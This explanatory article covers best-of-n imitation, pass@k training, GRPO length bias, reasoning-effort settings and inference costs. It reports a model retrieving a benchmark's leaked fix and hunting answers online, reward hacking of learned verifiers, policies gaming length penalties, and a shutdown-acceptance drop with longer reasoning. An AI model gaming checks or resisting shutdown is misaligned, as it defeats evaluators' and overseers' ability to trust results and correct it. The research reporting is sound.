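Best-of-n is hard to improve on as a target for training. Best-of-16 reaches a proxy win rate of 94.1% at a KL divergence of 1.835 nats, and the lowest possible divergence at that win rate is 1.833 nats. *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (2024) proves, under simplifying assumptions, that best-of-n becomes equivalent to the exact solution of the KL-penalised objective for long answers if n grows exponentially with the answer's length.

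The imitation methods differ in how they measure the distance from this target.

| Method | What training minimises | Source of the training answers |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on selected answers | KL(π_BoN ‖ π) | Winners among n answers from the reference policy |
| Variational best-of-n | KL(π ‖ π_BoN) | The policy in training |
| BOND | A weighted average of the two | Both |

KL divergence isn't symmetric, so the first two objectives penalize different mistakes most heavily. Suppose a policy writes only half of the answers that best-of-n would return, in the right proportions. The second objective is just log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the first is infinite because the other half is missing. Now suppose a policy imitates best-of-n half the time and writes nonsense otherwise. The first objective is 0.69 nats, but the second is very large because best-of-n almost never returns nonsense. BOND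 combines the two objectives to discourage both mistakes.

#### How much of the gain imitation recovers

*Variational Best-of-N Alignment* (Amini, Vieira and colleagues, 2024) introduces variational best-of-n. The method estimates an answer's rank by counting how many answers sampled from the reference policy score lower. It draws these samples once, before training, and the developer can then choose any n without sampling more. For 5,000 movie-review prompts, a statistical test found no difference between estimates from 250 answers and from 600.

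Even 32 answers per prompt gave competitive results in a test with n = 10, but a large n requires more. With n = 100, the best answer falls in the top 1/32 of answers about 96% of the time, and a sample of 32 is too small to distinguish well between answers in that range.

Amini and colleagues trained GPT-2 on a task that rewarded positive movie reviews, using several methods and penalty strengths. They then picked out the runs with the best trade-off between KL divergence and either win rate or average reward. The table shows how many of those runs came from each method. BoNBoN, another imitation method, combines fine-tuning on winners with a loss that compares the best and worst answers.

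| Method | Share of best runs, win rate against KL | Share of best runs, reward against KL |
|---|---|---|
| Variational best-of-n | 50% | 50% |
| DPO | 42% | 10% |
| PPO with KL penalty | 4% | 33% |
| BoNBoN | 4% | 7% |

Best-of-n itself did better than all of them. Simple fine-tuning on the winners gave a poor trade-off.

They also trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model to write Reddit summaries, with n = 100, and scored the results with a larger reward model. Exact best-of-100, which has a KL divergence of about 3.6 nats from the starting model, gave the best summaries. Variational best-of-n came closest to that quality, clearly beating PPO when sampling was less random and roughly matching it otherwise. For one post, the starting model's summary scored 3.08, PPO's 4.59, variational best-of-n's 6.79 and best-of-100's 9.18. On that post, variational best-of-n recovered 61% of the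 gain from sampling and PPO recovered 25%, but scores for single summaries are too noisy to show the average reliably.

The training posts were all about relationships, yet the trained models mostly did as well on other topics. This is somewhat reassuring for uses that differ from training, but the change was mild because the other posts came from the same website.

Sessa and colleagues compared the objectives on news summaries, with n = 8. BOND's combined objective came close to the best-of-8 distribution in both directions. It raised the average rank of the answers about as much as the second objective alone did, and more than fine-tuning on winners did.

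BOND avoids drawing many samples per prompt by training in rounds with a small n. The best of two answers from a best-of-2 policy has the same distribution as the best of four from the original policy, so four rounds with n = 2, each learned perfectly, would produce the best-of-16 policy. The practical version, J-BOND, replaces separate rounds with a comparison model, called the anchor, that slowly follows the policy. At each step, J-BOND generates one answer from the policy and two from the anchor. The policy's answer receives a reward of −log 16 if it scores below both anchor answers, and 0 otherwise. A median answer scores below both a quarter of the time, so its average reward is about −0.69, or log 0.5, which is the target reward for that rank.

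On Google's Gemma 7B, J-BOND achieved a higher reward at a given KL divergence than ordinary reinforcement learning with any of four penalty strengths, and Google used it to train the Gemma 1.1 models. The proxy reward keeps rising as training continues, so the developer doesn't have to choose a penalty strength in advance, but also can't tell from the reward when to stop. Ten perfect rounds of best-of-2 would equal best-of-1,024, with a KL divergence of 5.9 nats, and twenty would equal best-of-1,048,576, with 12.9 nats.

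### Training and later selection multiply

A developer can train a model to imitate best-of-n and then sample from it several times. Suppose a fraction u of the original model's answers score below a given reward. If the trained model imitates best-of-16 perfectly, one of its answers scores below that reward with probability u^16, and 16 independent answers all do with probability (u^16)^16, or u^256. Selecting the best of the 16 with the same reward model is therefore equivalent to best-of-256 from the original model. The KL divergence from the original model is 4.5 nats, compared with 1.8 for a single answer from the trained model.

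The table applies Gao and colleagues' law for best-of-n to the two invented reward models from the earlier example, with α = 1 and β = 0.2 or 0.4, to show how this can affect true quality.

| Use of the reward model | Equivalent n | KL divergence (nats) | True gain, β = 0.2 | True gain, β = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-16 sampling or perfect imitation of it | 16 | 1.8 | 0.99 | 0.62 |
| Imitation, then best-of-16 sampling | 256 | 4.5 | 1.22 | 0.31 |
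| Two rounds of imitation, then best-of-16 sampling | 4,096 | 7.3 | 1.24 | −0.22 |

With the better reward model, sampling after training still helps. With the worse one, best-of-16 is close to the best setting for the original model but halves the gain when used after training. A number of samples that works well before training may therefore be too high afterwards.

Suppose a model is trained to imitate best-of-m sampling, and quality would have peaked at N answers sampled from the original model. Sampling from the trained model then improves quality only up to about N/m answers. If the peak was at 64, a model trained on best-of-16 reaches it with about four answers. If the peak was at 12, extra sampling doesn't help because the same training has already taken the model past the peak.

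Real models will not follow this rule exactly. Imitation is imperfect, and a model that has lost variety gains less from each extra sample. Reinforcement learning may also change the policy in ways that best-of-n would not. The multiplication requires the same reward model at both stages. If the second scorer makes different mistakes, it can reject answers that the first one overrated. If a program can check answers perfectly, extra samples do no harm. Otherwise, the developer should measure the true quality of the trained model's selected answers at several values of n instead of keeping the old value.

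### Training for a known number of samples

Imitating best-of-n is meant to produce a good single answer. A developer who plans to keep sampling may need a different model.

Suppose a model can use two methods on a set of problems. Method A always solves 60% of the problems and never solves the other 40%, which method B always solves. The model can't distinguish the two kinds of problem, so training can only change how often it uses each method. The last column shows the results of resampling with the earlier verifier, which accepts every correct answer and 10% of wrong ones.

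| Share of answers using method A | Accuracy of one answer | At least one of 16 correct | Accuracy with the imperfect verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 90% | 58% | 93% | 80% |
| 50% | 50% | over 99.9% | 91% |

If the model gives only one answer, it does best by always using method A. If it gives 16, it does best by splitting its answers almost evenly between the methods, even though each answer is then less likely to be correct. Ordinary reinforcement learning pushes the model towards always using method A.

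#### Giving more weight to hard prompts

If a model answers a prompt correctly with probability p, a small increase in p raises pass@n by about n(1 − p)^(n−1) times that increase. For n = 16, this factor is 13.8 at p = 1%, 3.3 at p = 10% and 0.0005 at p = 50%. Training for 16 attempts should therefore concentrate on prompts the model rarely solves and almost ignore those it solves half the time.

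In *Inference-Aware Fine-Tuning for Best-of-N Sampling in Large Language Models*, Chow, Tennenholtz and colleagues (2024) derived rules for training a model to succeed in at least one of many attempts. They trained Gemma 2B on MATH problems and on short programs. Training for many attempts raised pass@32 on MATH from 60.0% to 67.0% and pass@16 on HumanEval from 61.6% to 67.1%. Ordinary reinforcement learning lowered the HumanEval figure to 59.8%.

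A second version of the method accounts for the verifier's errors. During training, a learned verifier selects one of 32 answers, but the reward depends on whether that answer is correct. The policy can then learn to avoid incorrect answers that the verifier scores highly. This raised best-of-32 accuracy on MATH from 26.8% to 30.8%, while ordinary reinforcement learning on the verifier's score did poorly, probably because of reward hacking. Single-answer accuracy also rose, from 22% to 26%, so a large part of the gain did not depend on selection.

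Training with the learned verifier hardly improved pass@32, and training for pass@32 helped much less when the learned verifier selected the final answer. The scorer used in training should therefore match the one used at inference.

Raising the sampling temperature takes less compute and also gives varied answers. Chow and colleagues found that the best temperature for pass@n rose with n. With the learned verifier, however, lower temperatures generally worked better, because random sampling produced more bad answers that the verifier could wrongly select.

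#### Changing the reward

*InfAlign* (Balashankar, Sun and colleagues, 2024) extends the idea to tasks without a correct answer. It proves that for any sampling procedure, some transformation of the reward makes ordinary KL-penalised training produce the best policy for that procedure.

Their practical method first samples 100 reference answers per prompt and replaces each reward score with its percentile u. It then transforms u, using e^(10u) for best-of-4, and runs PPO on the result. A rise from the 90th percentile to the 100th then increases the reward 148 times as much as a rise from the 40th to the 50th. A poor answer does little harm when three others might replace it, so training can focus on making the best one excellent.

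The opposite transformation, −e^(−10u), penalises answers in the lowest reward percentiles most heavily. This suits safety training against an attacker who repeats a harmful request until the model complies, because only the worst answer matters in that case.

Balashankar and colleagues compared the best of four answers from each trained model with the best of four from the starting model. InfAlign's win rate was up to 3% higher than the best competing method's on helpful dialogue and up to 8% higher on Reddit summaries. In the safety test, which compared the worst answers, the improvement was up to 5%.

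A larger reward model evaluated these results, and it agreed with human labels only 76% to 78% of the time. This matters more here than usual because the transformation for best-of-n puts almost all the weight on the top-ranked answers, which a flawed reward model is most likely to overrate.

#### Pass@k training

In *Pass@k Training for Adaptively Balancing Exploration and Exploitation of Large Reasoning Models* (Chen, Qin and colleagues, 2025), a group of k answers receives a reward of 1 if at least one is correct. The method samples a larger set of answers and directly calculates each answer's average advantage across all possible groups of k. The table shows the advantage of a correct answer for a set of eight and k = 4.

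| Correct answers out of 8 | GRPO | Pass@4 training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.65 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.73 | 0.52 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.12 |
| 5 | 0.77 | 0 |

With five correct answers, only three are wrong, so every group of four contains a correct one and there is nothing left to learn. GRPO would keep reinforcing the correct answers and make them more alike.

Chen and colleagues trained two Qwen2.5 models on logic and number puzzles. Each cell gives accuracy with one answer, then with k answers.

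| Training | 7B model | 32B model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.7% / 10.1% | 10.9% / 21.6% |
| Reward for single answers | 12.9% / 21.3% | 45.2% / 56.0% |
| Reward for pass@k | 17.9% / 29.8% | 44.5% / 57.4% |
| Pass@k, then single answers | 30.8% / 40.6% | 46.8% / 57.9% |

The larger model showed the expected trade-off, but it was small. Single-answer training scored 0.7 points higher when the model gave one answer, and pass@k training scored 1.4 points higher when it gave k. In the smaller model, pass@k training was better on both measures. Single-answer training seems to have narrowed the model too early to a few familiar approaches, while the pass@k reward kept it exploring others. A direct bonus for varied output did worse than pass@k training and, at its strongest setting, made training collapse.

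Both models did best when ordinary training followed pass@k training, though the extra round of training may account for part of the gain. In that round, the smaller model improved most on cryptography puzzles, where its single-answer accuracy rose from 14.0% to 96.9%.

A program can check the answers to these puzzles, so a group earns its reward only when it contains a real solution. With a learned reward model, the highest-scoring answer in a group might be one that the model overrates. Training on the highest score would then teach the policy to produce at least one overrated answer in every k samples, and best-of-k would select it.

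## Longer reasoning: accuracy, length and price

A developer can let the model write one longer answer, mostly reasoning before the conclusion, instead of sampling more answers. Current models learn to reason this way during reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, and with many of them the user can choose how much reasoning to pay for.

### Why answers grow during training

A programmatic check scores only the final answer, not the text that leads up to it. Training can still make answers longer if a longer procedure works better. Suppose a model rechecks its arithmetic in 20% of its answers, and is right 60% of the time when it does and 40% when it doesn't. The average reward is 0.44. Answers with a recheck average 0.16 above that and the others 0.04 below it, so training makes rechecking more common, which lengthens the answers.

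The base model usually reconsiders its work in this way even before reinforcement learning. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave 500 mathematics questions to DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model from which DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, and it already wrote things like "wait" and "let's try again". R1-Zero used such phrases more often, but its answers with them were not necessarily more accurate than those without them. That comparison is hard to interpret because a model may reconsider more often on questions it finds difficult.

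Developers can drop the KL penalty when a rule supplies the reward, since a rule doesn't lose accuracy as the policy moves away from its starting point. Without the penalty, the policy can change its answers a great deal, including their length.

### The length bias in GRPO

The second reason for growth is a flaw in the training objective. For a group of G answers to one question, and leaving aside the clipping that limits each update, GRPO changes the model's weights in the direction

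(1/G) · Σᵢ (1/Lᵢ) · Aᵢ · Σₜ ∇log π(token t of answer i)

where Lᵢ is the number of tokens in answer i, and ∇log π is the direction that makes a token more probable. The advantage is

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − average reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

The factor 1/Lᵢ spreads an answer's advantage over its tokens, so each token of a long answer gets less of it. This favours short answers among the correct ones but long answers among the wrong ones, since a long wrong answer loses less probability per token.

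Dr. GRPO, the correction by Liu, Chen and colleagues, removes the divisions by length and by the standard deviation. It divides by a constant instead, such as the maximum answer length. The table shows the effect for a group of eight answers, two of them correct, with a constant of 5,000.

| Answer | Advantage per token in GRPO (thousandths) | In Dr. GRPO (thousandths) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, 500 tokens | 3.46 | 0.15 |
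| Correct, 5,000 tokens | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Wrong, 500 tokens | −1.15 | −0.05 |
| Wrong, 5,000 tokens | −0.12 | −0.05 |

GRPO discourages the short wrong answer ten times as strongly per token as the long one. The columns also differ in overall scale, but that doesn't matter because the developer can change the learning rate.

Dividing by the standard deviation causes a separate bias towards questions on which nearly all answers get the same reward. With 64 answers, a question the model solves once gets about four times the weight of one it solves 32 times.

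Liu, Chen and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with both GRPO and Dr. GRPO. Answers grew longer as the reward rose in both cases, so the bias doesn't explain all of the growth. Under GRPO, but not Dr. GRPO, answers kept growing after the reward had begun to level off. On the test benchmarks, Dr. GRPO's wrong answers were much shorter than GRPO's, and accuracy was about the same. The researchers also found the division by length in five popular open-source implementations of PPO, although PPO's published formula doesn't contain it.

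Other papers support the mechanism but disagree about how large its effect is. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) reports that training on both correct and incorrect answers produced longer outputs than training on correct ones alone. *Fast-Slow Thinking GRPO for Large Vision-Language Model Reasoning* (2025) argues that the bias should lengthen answers more on hard questions, where most answers are wrong. But according to *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026), correct and incorrect answers roughly balance each other within a GRPO update, so the bias has little effect there. It matters more in GSPO, a later algorithm that works with the probability of whole answers.

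Developers now have several ways to weight tokens. DAPO, another variant of GRPO, gives every token in the group equal weight, as *λ-GRPO* (2025) explains. A rise in answer length during training is therefore weak evidence of better reasoning unless one knows which weighting the developer used. (This bias is also separate from the preference for long answers that some reward models learn from human comparisons.)

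### What extra reasoning adds to accuracy

Many 2026 models have an effort setting that changes how much they reason before answering. *Argo-Bench* (2026) tests agents on large data-analysis workflows like those companies use. The table gives average scores for four of the models it tests.

| Model | Low | Medium | High | Extra high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 32.6 | 49.6 | 55.5 | 59.5 |
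| GPT-6 Astra | 33.3 | 45.1 | 47.6 | 51.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 19.5 | 25.4 | 40.3 | 51.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 11.3 | 11.7 | 14.2 | 17.4 |

More effort helped at every step. The gains shrank for Opus 5.5, but Sonnet 5.5 gained most from the last two steps.

As reasoning gets longer, each extra token usually adds less accuracy, even where accuracy keeps rising. *Mine Odyssey* (2026), a benchmark of spatial tasks for agents, reports that going from low to medium effort raised Claude Opus 5's score by 4.4 percentage points and used 28,300 more tokens per task. Going from high to maximum effort raised it by 6.1 points and used 105,100 more tokens per task, so the gain per token was just over a third as large. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* describes the same levelling off as typical of reasoning models.

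On some tasks, a strong model gains little from longer reasoning. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) tested how well models identify which meaning a word has in a sentence. GPT-5.5's accuracy rose only from 95.0% at low effort to 95.6% at its highest, while the much weaker GPT-5 Nano gained more than seven points.

Reasoning also can't recover a fact that the model never learned. In *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025) tested 14 reasoning models on factual questions without access to other sources. More reasoning didn't consistently improve accuracy and often led to more false statements, largely because the models attempted questions they would otherwise have declined. Their theoretical explanation is that a fixed model that keeps processing its own text receives no new information about the right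 answer. This limit matters less in mathematics, where the question usually determines the answer and the model only has to work it out.

Token counts are a poor guide to quality when comparing different models. On the scientific-judgement tasks in *SciResearch-Eval* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 needed one of its two highest settings to match GPT-6 Astra at its default setting. At those two settings, Opus 5.5 wrote a median of 47,000 to 76,000 tokens per task, compared with Astra's 3,300.

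### When longer reasoning makes answers worse

*Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes tasks built so that more reasoning lowered accuracy. In one task, each prompt listed two fruits, such as an apple and an orange, and asked how many there were, so the correct answer was always 2. The prompts also included irrelevant Python code or statements about probabilities.

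They varied length in two ways. In the controlled setup, they asked the model for a certain amount of reasoning and compared average accuracy at each requested amount. In the natural setup, they gave no instruction about length, sampled five answers to each question, and ranked them from shortest to longest.

Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from nearly 100% to between 85% and 90% as its reasoning grew longer when the question included statements about probabilities, and to about 80% when it included Python code. DeepSeek R1 was stable in the controlled setup, but in the natural setup its accuracy dropped from 70% for the shortest answers to 30% for the longest when the question contained five irrelevant statements. OpenAI's o3 was more stable, but it did badly when a trivial question resembled a famous puzzle such as the birthday paradox. It did better after Gema and colleagues added distracting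 text that made the puzzle harder to recognise.

In another task, the models predicted students' grades from their habits. Without reasoning, Claude Opus 4 relied mostly on hours of study, the best predictor. With more reasoning, it gave more weight to sleep and stress, and its predictions got worse. Showing the model a few examples of real students and their grades largely corrected this.

Comparing a model's shorter and longer answers to the same question can show accuracy falling with length even when length does no harm. For example, a model might answer a question quickly and correctly 70% of the time, and the other 30% of the time get confused, write a long answer and get it wrong. Among five answers, the shortest would then be correct 99.8% of the time and the longest only 17%. Cutting the reasoning short would not help, because the confusion causes both the length and the error. Comparisons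 across questions have a similar problem, because *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (2025) found that models write more on harder questions.

This objection mostly doesn't apply to the controlled results, because the experimenters set the budget before the model received the question, but those results were also weaker. On logic puzzles, all the models got worse with length in the natural setup. Under controlled budgets, Opus 4 improved, then declined, then recovered, and most of o3's changes were within the margin of error. The decline on the counting task is the best evidence that extra reasoning itself can lower accuracy. Even there, a request to think very hard about a trivial question may lead the model to treat the question as harder than it looks.

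A plausible reason longer reasoning can lower accuracy is that models abandon correct answers. In *When More Thinking Hurts*, Zhou, Ling and colleagues observed this more often with extended reasoning. *Thinking Long, but Short* (2026) likewise suggests that repeated self-revision is the main cause of lost accuracy.

Longer reasoning can change other behaviour too. When Gema and colleagues asked models whether they minded being shut down, Claude Sonnet 4's accepting answers fell from 60% to 47% as reasoning increased, while o3's rose slightly, from 72% to 76%. Most results on their other safety questions were flat or noisy, so the drop is a finding about one model on one set of questions.

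### Reversals in 2026 models

Gema and colleagues tested models from 2025, and evaluations of newer models use different tasks. In *Argo-Bench*, every decline at higher effort was 2 points or less and within the margin of error. In the word-meaning test, Grok 4.3 lost 0.2 points.

Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026) looked at individual tasks instead of averages in *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*. On Terminal-Bench, where agents work at a computer's command line, each of the eight models failed some tasks at its highest effort that it had solved at its lowest. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 76 of 89 tasks at high effort and 73 at extra high. At extra high, it failed eight tasks it had solved at high effort and solved five it had failed.

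Much of this could be luck, because each model attempted each task only once per setting. A model that solves a task 80% of the time at every setting will still succeed at low effort and fail at high effort in 16% of comparisons. Thirteen coin tosses will split 8 to 5 or more unevenly 58% of the time. When Sun and colleagues ran a further test with four attempts per setting, they found reversals at rates comparable to chance. They therefore don't claim that more effort lowered the probability of success on those tasks.

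On ordinary benchmarks, more effort usually helps current models or makes little difference. These models may still have the problem Gema and colleagues found, because the models they tested in 2025 also kept high accuracy with long reasoning on standard arithmetic benchmarks. Accuracy fell on tasks chosen to provoke a decline, such as counting questions with irrelevant text and logic puzzles with many interlocking clues. A developer whose prompts contain many constraints or a lot of irrelevant material, such as loosely related search results, should test several effort settings on those prompts.

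### How length differs from selection

These declines have a different cause from the decline in best-of-n sampling, which comes from choosing among samples by an imperfect score. A 20,000-token answer is still a single sample from the policy, and no reward model selects it at inference. If the training reward was flawed, however, the policy may use the extra tokens badly.

This difference disappears when a model can test its work against a flawed check while it reasons. An agent that rewrites a program until it passes the visible tests is resampling against an imperfect verifier within a single answer, and more reasoning effort lets it make more attempts.

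More reasoning effort can also give a model more opportunity to find a shortcut. SWE-Bench Pro tests whether agents can fix problems in real software, and its original version left the correct fix in the project's history. Sun and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol read that fix on 15.9% of tasks at low effort and on 75.0% at extra high effort. When they removed the history and blocked most internet access, the model's success rate at extra high effort fell from 77.3% to 59.1%, and it still tried to find the answer online on 68.2% of tasks. Part of the apparent benefit of reasoning on the original benchmark therefore came from retrieving the answer.

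### Controlling length

The simplest way to shorten answers is to charge for each token during training:

reward = correctness − λ · (number of tokens)

With λ = 0.00005, a token is worth using only if it raises the chance of a correct answer by at least 0.005 percentage points. Suppose 500 tokens give 95% accuracy on an easy question and 3,000 give 97%. The extra tokens add 0.02 to the expected reward for correctness but 0.125 to the length penalty, so training favours the short answer.

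Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, instead trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to follow a length given in the prompt while still rewarding accuracy. A reward for hitting a target of N tokens with an answer of n tokens can take the form

reward = correctness − α · |n − N|

so missing the target in either direction lowers the reward. The user can then trade accuracy against cost without retraining. Aggarwal and Welleck report a better trade-off than s1, an earlier method that controls length from outside by cutting reasoning off or forcing it to continue. They also report that their small model beat GPT-4o when both used the same amount of reasoning.

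The *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025) describes how the model's Korean developers used this approach. They first trained the model for about 300 steps to match budgets between 1,024 and 16,384 tokens. For about 100 more steps, they treated the budget as a maximum so that the model could learn to stop earlier when possible.

Developers of commercial models implement effort settings in different ways, so "high" doesn't mean the same thing from one model to another. Sun and colleagues summarise several of these methods. OpenAI trained gpt-oss to follow effort keywords in its instructions. Qwen3 interrupts its reasoning when it reaches a limit. Kimi K3's developers penalised it during training for exceeding a token budget that varied by problem, and Inkling's developers penalised it for each token, by an amount that depended on the requested effort.

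The results for Claude Opus 5 in *Mine Odyssey* show how much accuracy a user gives up by choosing a lower setting.

| Effort | Tokens per task | Success rate | Tokens saved against maximum | Success lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 73,200 | 35.0% | 71% | 15.6 points |
| Medium | 101,500 | 39.4% | 59% | 11.2 points |
| High | 144,800 | 44.5% | 42% | 6.1 points |
| Maximum | 249,900 | 50.6% | – | – |

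These savings reduce accuracy, and they are averages over easy and hard tasks. A better rule would save tokens mainly on tasks where extra tokens don't help. Models are not yet good at choosing how much effort a task needs. When Sun and colleagues let models pick an effort level from the task description, the choices were not consistently better than random.

Starting at the lowest effort and retrying at the highest after a failure worked better. Compared with always using the highest effort, it lowered the median cost by 25.3% on competition mathematics, 41.5% on graduate-level science questions and 15.5% on the corrected version of SWE-Bench Pro. It solved at least as many tasks in every case, which is unsurprising because two attempts with a reliable check rarely do worse than one. In ordinary use, a flawed check would accept some wrong first answers and reduce the benefit.

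#### How a policy can exploit a length penalty

Because a length penalty is part of the reward, a policy can raise its score in unwanted ways, such as giving up on hard questions. Suppose a model has a 2% chance of solving a problem with 300 tokens and a 40% chance with 10,000. If a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and each token incurs a penalty of λ = 0.00005, the expected rewards are 0.005 and −0.10, so training teaches the model to guess quickly, even if the user would have paid for the longer attempt.

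GRPO can make this worse. If all the answers in a group are wrong, their rewards differ only in the length penalty. Dividing by the standard deviation cancels the penalty's weight λ, so even a tiny penalty produces full-sized advantages for the shortest wrong answers. A developer can avoid this by applying the length penalty only to correct answers.

An exact length target creates the opposite incentive, because a model that must write 4,000 tokens about a one-line calculation can earn its full reward by adding filler.

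A model can also move its work to tokens that the penalty doesn't count. If a developer penalizes only hidden reasoning, the model can reason in the visible answer or in the text it sends to its tools. Kimi K3's token budget also covers tool-call text, so the model can't avoid the budget by reasoning there. These examples follow from the formulas and don't show how often trained models behave this way. But Sun and colleagues saw work shift in a similar way when they turned reasoning off. On tasks that GPT-5.6 Luna solved at every setting, it made an average of 21.5 model calls without reasoning and 5.4 at low effort. Turning reasoning off made those tasks 4.58 times as expensive.

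### What the effort settings cost

For an agent, more reasoning per step can also mean fewer steps. The table shows GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar turn-based games, from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The costs are for the whole test. The standard software carries forward only the notes the model saves, while the other version preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations.

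| Effort | Standard software | With preserved reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2%, $49,791 | 96.7%, $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5%, $38,166 | 98.0%, $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6%, $48,090 | 98.4%, $19,285 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3%, $37,317 | 98.4%, $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |

From medium effort upwards, the standard version scored higher and cost less at each step. Low effort scored only half as much as no reasoning in that version, and ARC Prize doesn't explain why. With preserved reasoning, the cost fell at every step, but the scores were too close to perfect to show much difference. The choice of software mattered more than the effort setting. Even the best result with standard software cost more and solved far less than the cheapest result with preserved reasoning.

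Higher reasoning effort usually costs more. Sun and colleagues found that on SWE-Bench Pro tasks that GPT-5.6 Sol solved at every effort setting, its average cost rose from $0.27 at low effort to $1.24 at extra high. The number of model calls nearly doubled, and each call had to process the growing record of earlier work again. Across all the models and benchmarks, the highest setting cost up to 42 times as much as the lowest on tasks that a model solved at every setting.

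Another way to save money is to run a smaller model at maximum effort. In July 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares models, published scores on its general index for models running at maximum effort. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 59 at $1.04 per task. GPT-5.6 Terra scored 55 for about half that price, and Luna scored 51 for about a fifth. Claude Fable 5 scored one point more than Sol for about three times the price.

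### Whether inference will stay expensive

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) estimate in *The Price of Progress* that the price of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. Over the same period, the cost of running frontier models on these benchmarks has risen by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, because the models were larger and reasoned for longer.

Part of the fall in price comes from cheaper hardware and competition between providers. After adjusting for both, Gundlach and colleagues estimate that better algorithms cut prices by a factor of about 3 a year. This estimate is uncertain. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports it as 3.22 for graduate-level science questions, with a 90% confidence interval from 1.54 to 6.75.

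The philosopher Toby Ord's *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* examines how the cost of agents has changed as the length of tasks they can complete has grown rapidly. Ord found moderate evidence that frontier agents were becoming exponentially more expensive per hour of human work they replace. He also stressed that a developer pays for training once but for inference at every use, so progress that relies on longer reasoning brings a recurring expense.

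Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies AI trends, replied in February 2026. It agreed that inference is paid for at each use and that more inference is often an efficient way to solve tasks within a model's capabilities. But it argued that the expense may not last, because the cost of reaching any given capability falls so fast. It also questioned Ord's view that reinforcement learning scales poorly, noting that there is little data and that training has probably become more efficient since OpenAI's first reasoning models.

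The two positions concern different costs. If a task costs $100 today and the price falls by a factor of 5 to 10 a year, the same task will cost $1 to $4 in two years. But a company that always uses the newest model at its highest setting may see its bill rise every year. Epoch's argument also depends on the price continuing to fall, and the part of the decline that comes from competition could stop sooner than the rest.

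Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, challenged Ord's evidence more directly by comparing each agent's cost with a person's cost for the same task. The ratio of agent cost to human cost had not risen across successive frontier models, on tasks that each model completes half the time. Limiting an agent's spending to 1/32 of the human cost barely slowed the growth in the length of tasks that agents could complete.

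*Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, also from Redwood, explains why total cost can mislead. If one agent spends $1 on a task worth $100 of human work and its successor spends $10 on a task worth $1,000, the cost has risen tenfold but is still 1% of the human cost. Comparing an agent's cost with the human cost is more useful for deciding whether to use the agent, and on that measure Redwood's results count against Ord's conclusion.

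### Deciding whether to pay for more reasoning

Extra reasoning is worth buying when

(gain in accuracy) × (value of a correct answer) > extra cost per question

Suppose a higher reasoning setting uses 6,000 more tokens per question, at $10 per million, so each question costs $0.06 more. If accuracy rises by 3 percentage points, the developer pays $0.06 / 0.03, or $2, for each additional correct answer. The higher setting is worthwhile only if a correct answer is worth over $2 more than a wrong one. If a correct answer earns $1 and a wrong one causes $1.50 of damage, the difference is $2.50, so the extra reasoning is worthwhile.

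The time a user spends waiting can cost far more than the tokens. Sun and colleagues value that time at $33.54 an hour, the average wage in the United States. Generating 6,000 tokens at 100 tokens a second takes a minute, which is worth 56 cents at that rate. The table compares this case with two more selective ways of using the extra reasoning.

| Use of the higher setting | Average extra cost | Gain in accuracy | Cost per additional correct answer |
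|---|---|---|---|
| Every question, nobody waiting | 6 cents | 3 points | $2.00 |
| Every question, one person waiting | 62 cents | 3 points | $21 |
| Only the hardest fifth of questions, nobody waiting | 6 cents on each of these | 15 points on these | $0.40 |
| Only after a failed first attempt, nobody waiting | 1.6 cents | 3 points | $0.53 |

The third row assumes that the whole gain comes from the hardest questions and that the developer can identify them. The last row assumes that the first attempt succeeds 80% of the time, that a perfect check detects the failures, and that each retry uses 8,000 tokens.

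The same calculation applies to agents. In *Mine Odyssey*, going from low to maximum effort raised Claude Opus 5's cost by $8.74 per task and its success rate by 15.6 percentage points, so each additional success cost about $56.

Falling prices will make more of these purchases worthwhile. If the price per token fell fivefold, the threshold in the first row would drop from $2 to 40 cents. The threshold with a person waiting would drop only from $21 to about $19, unless the model also became faster.
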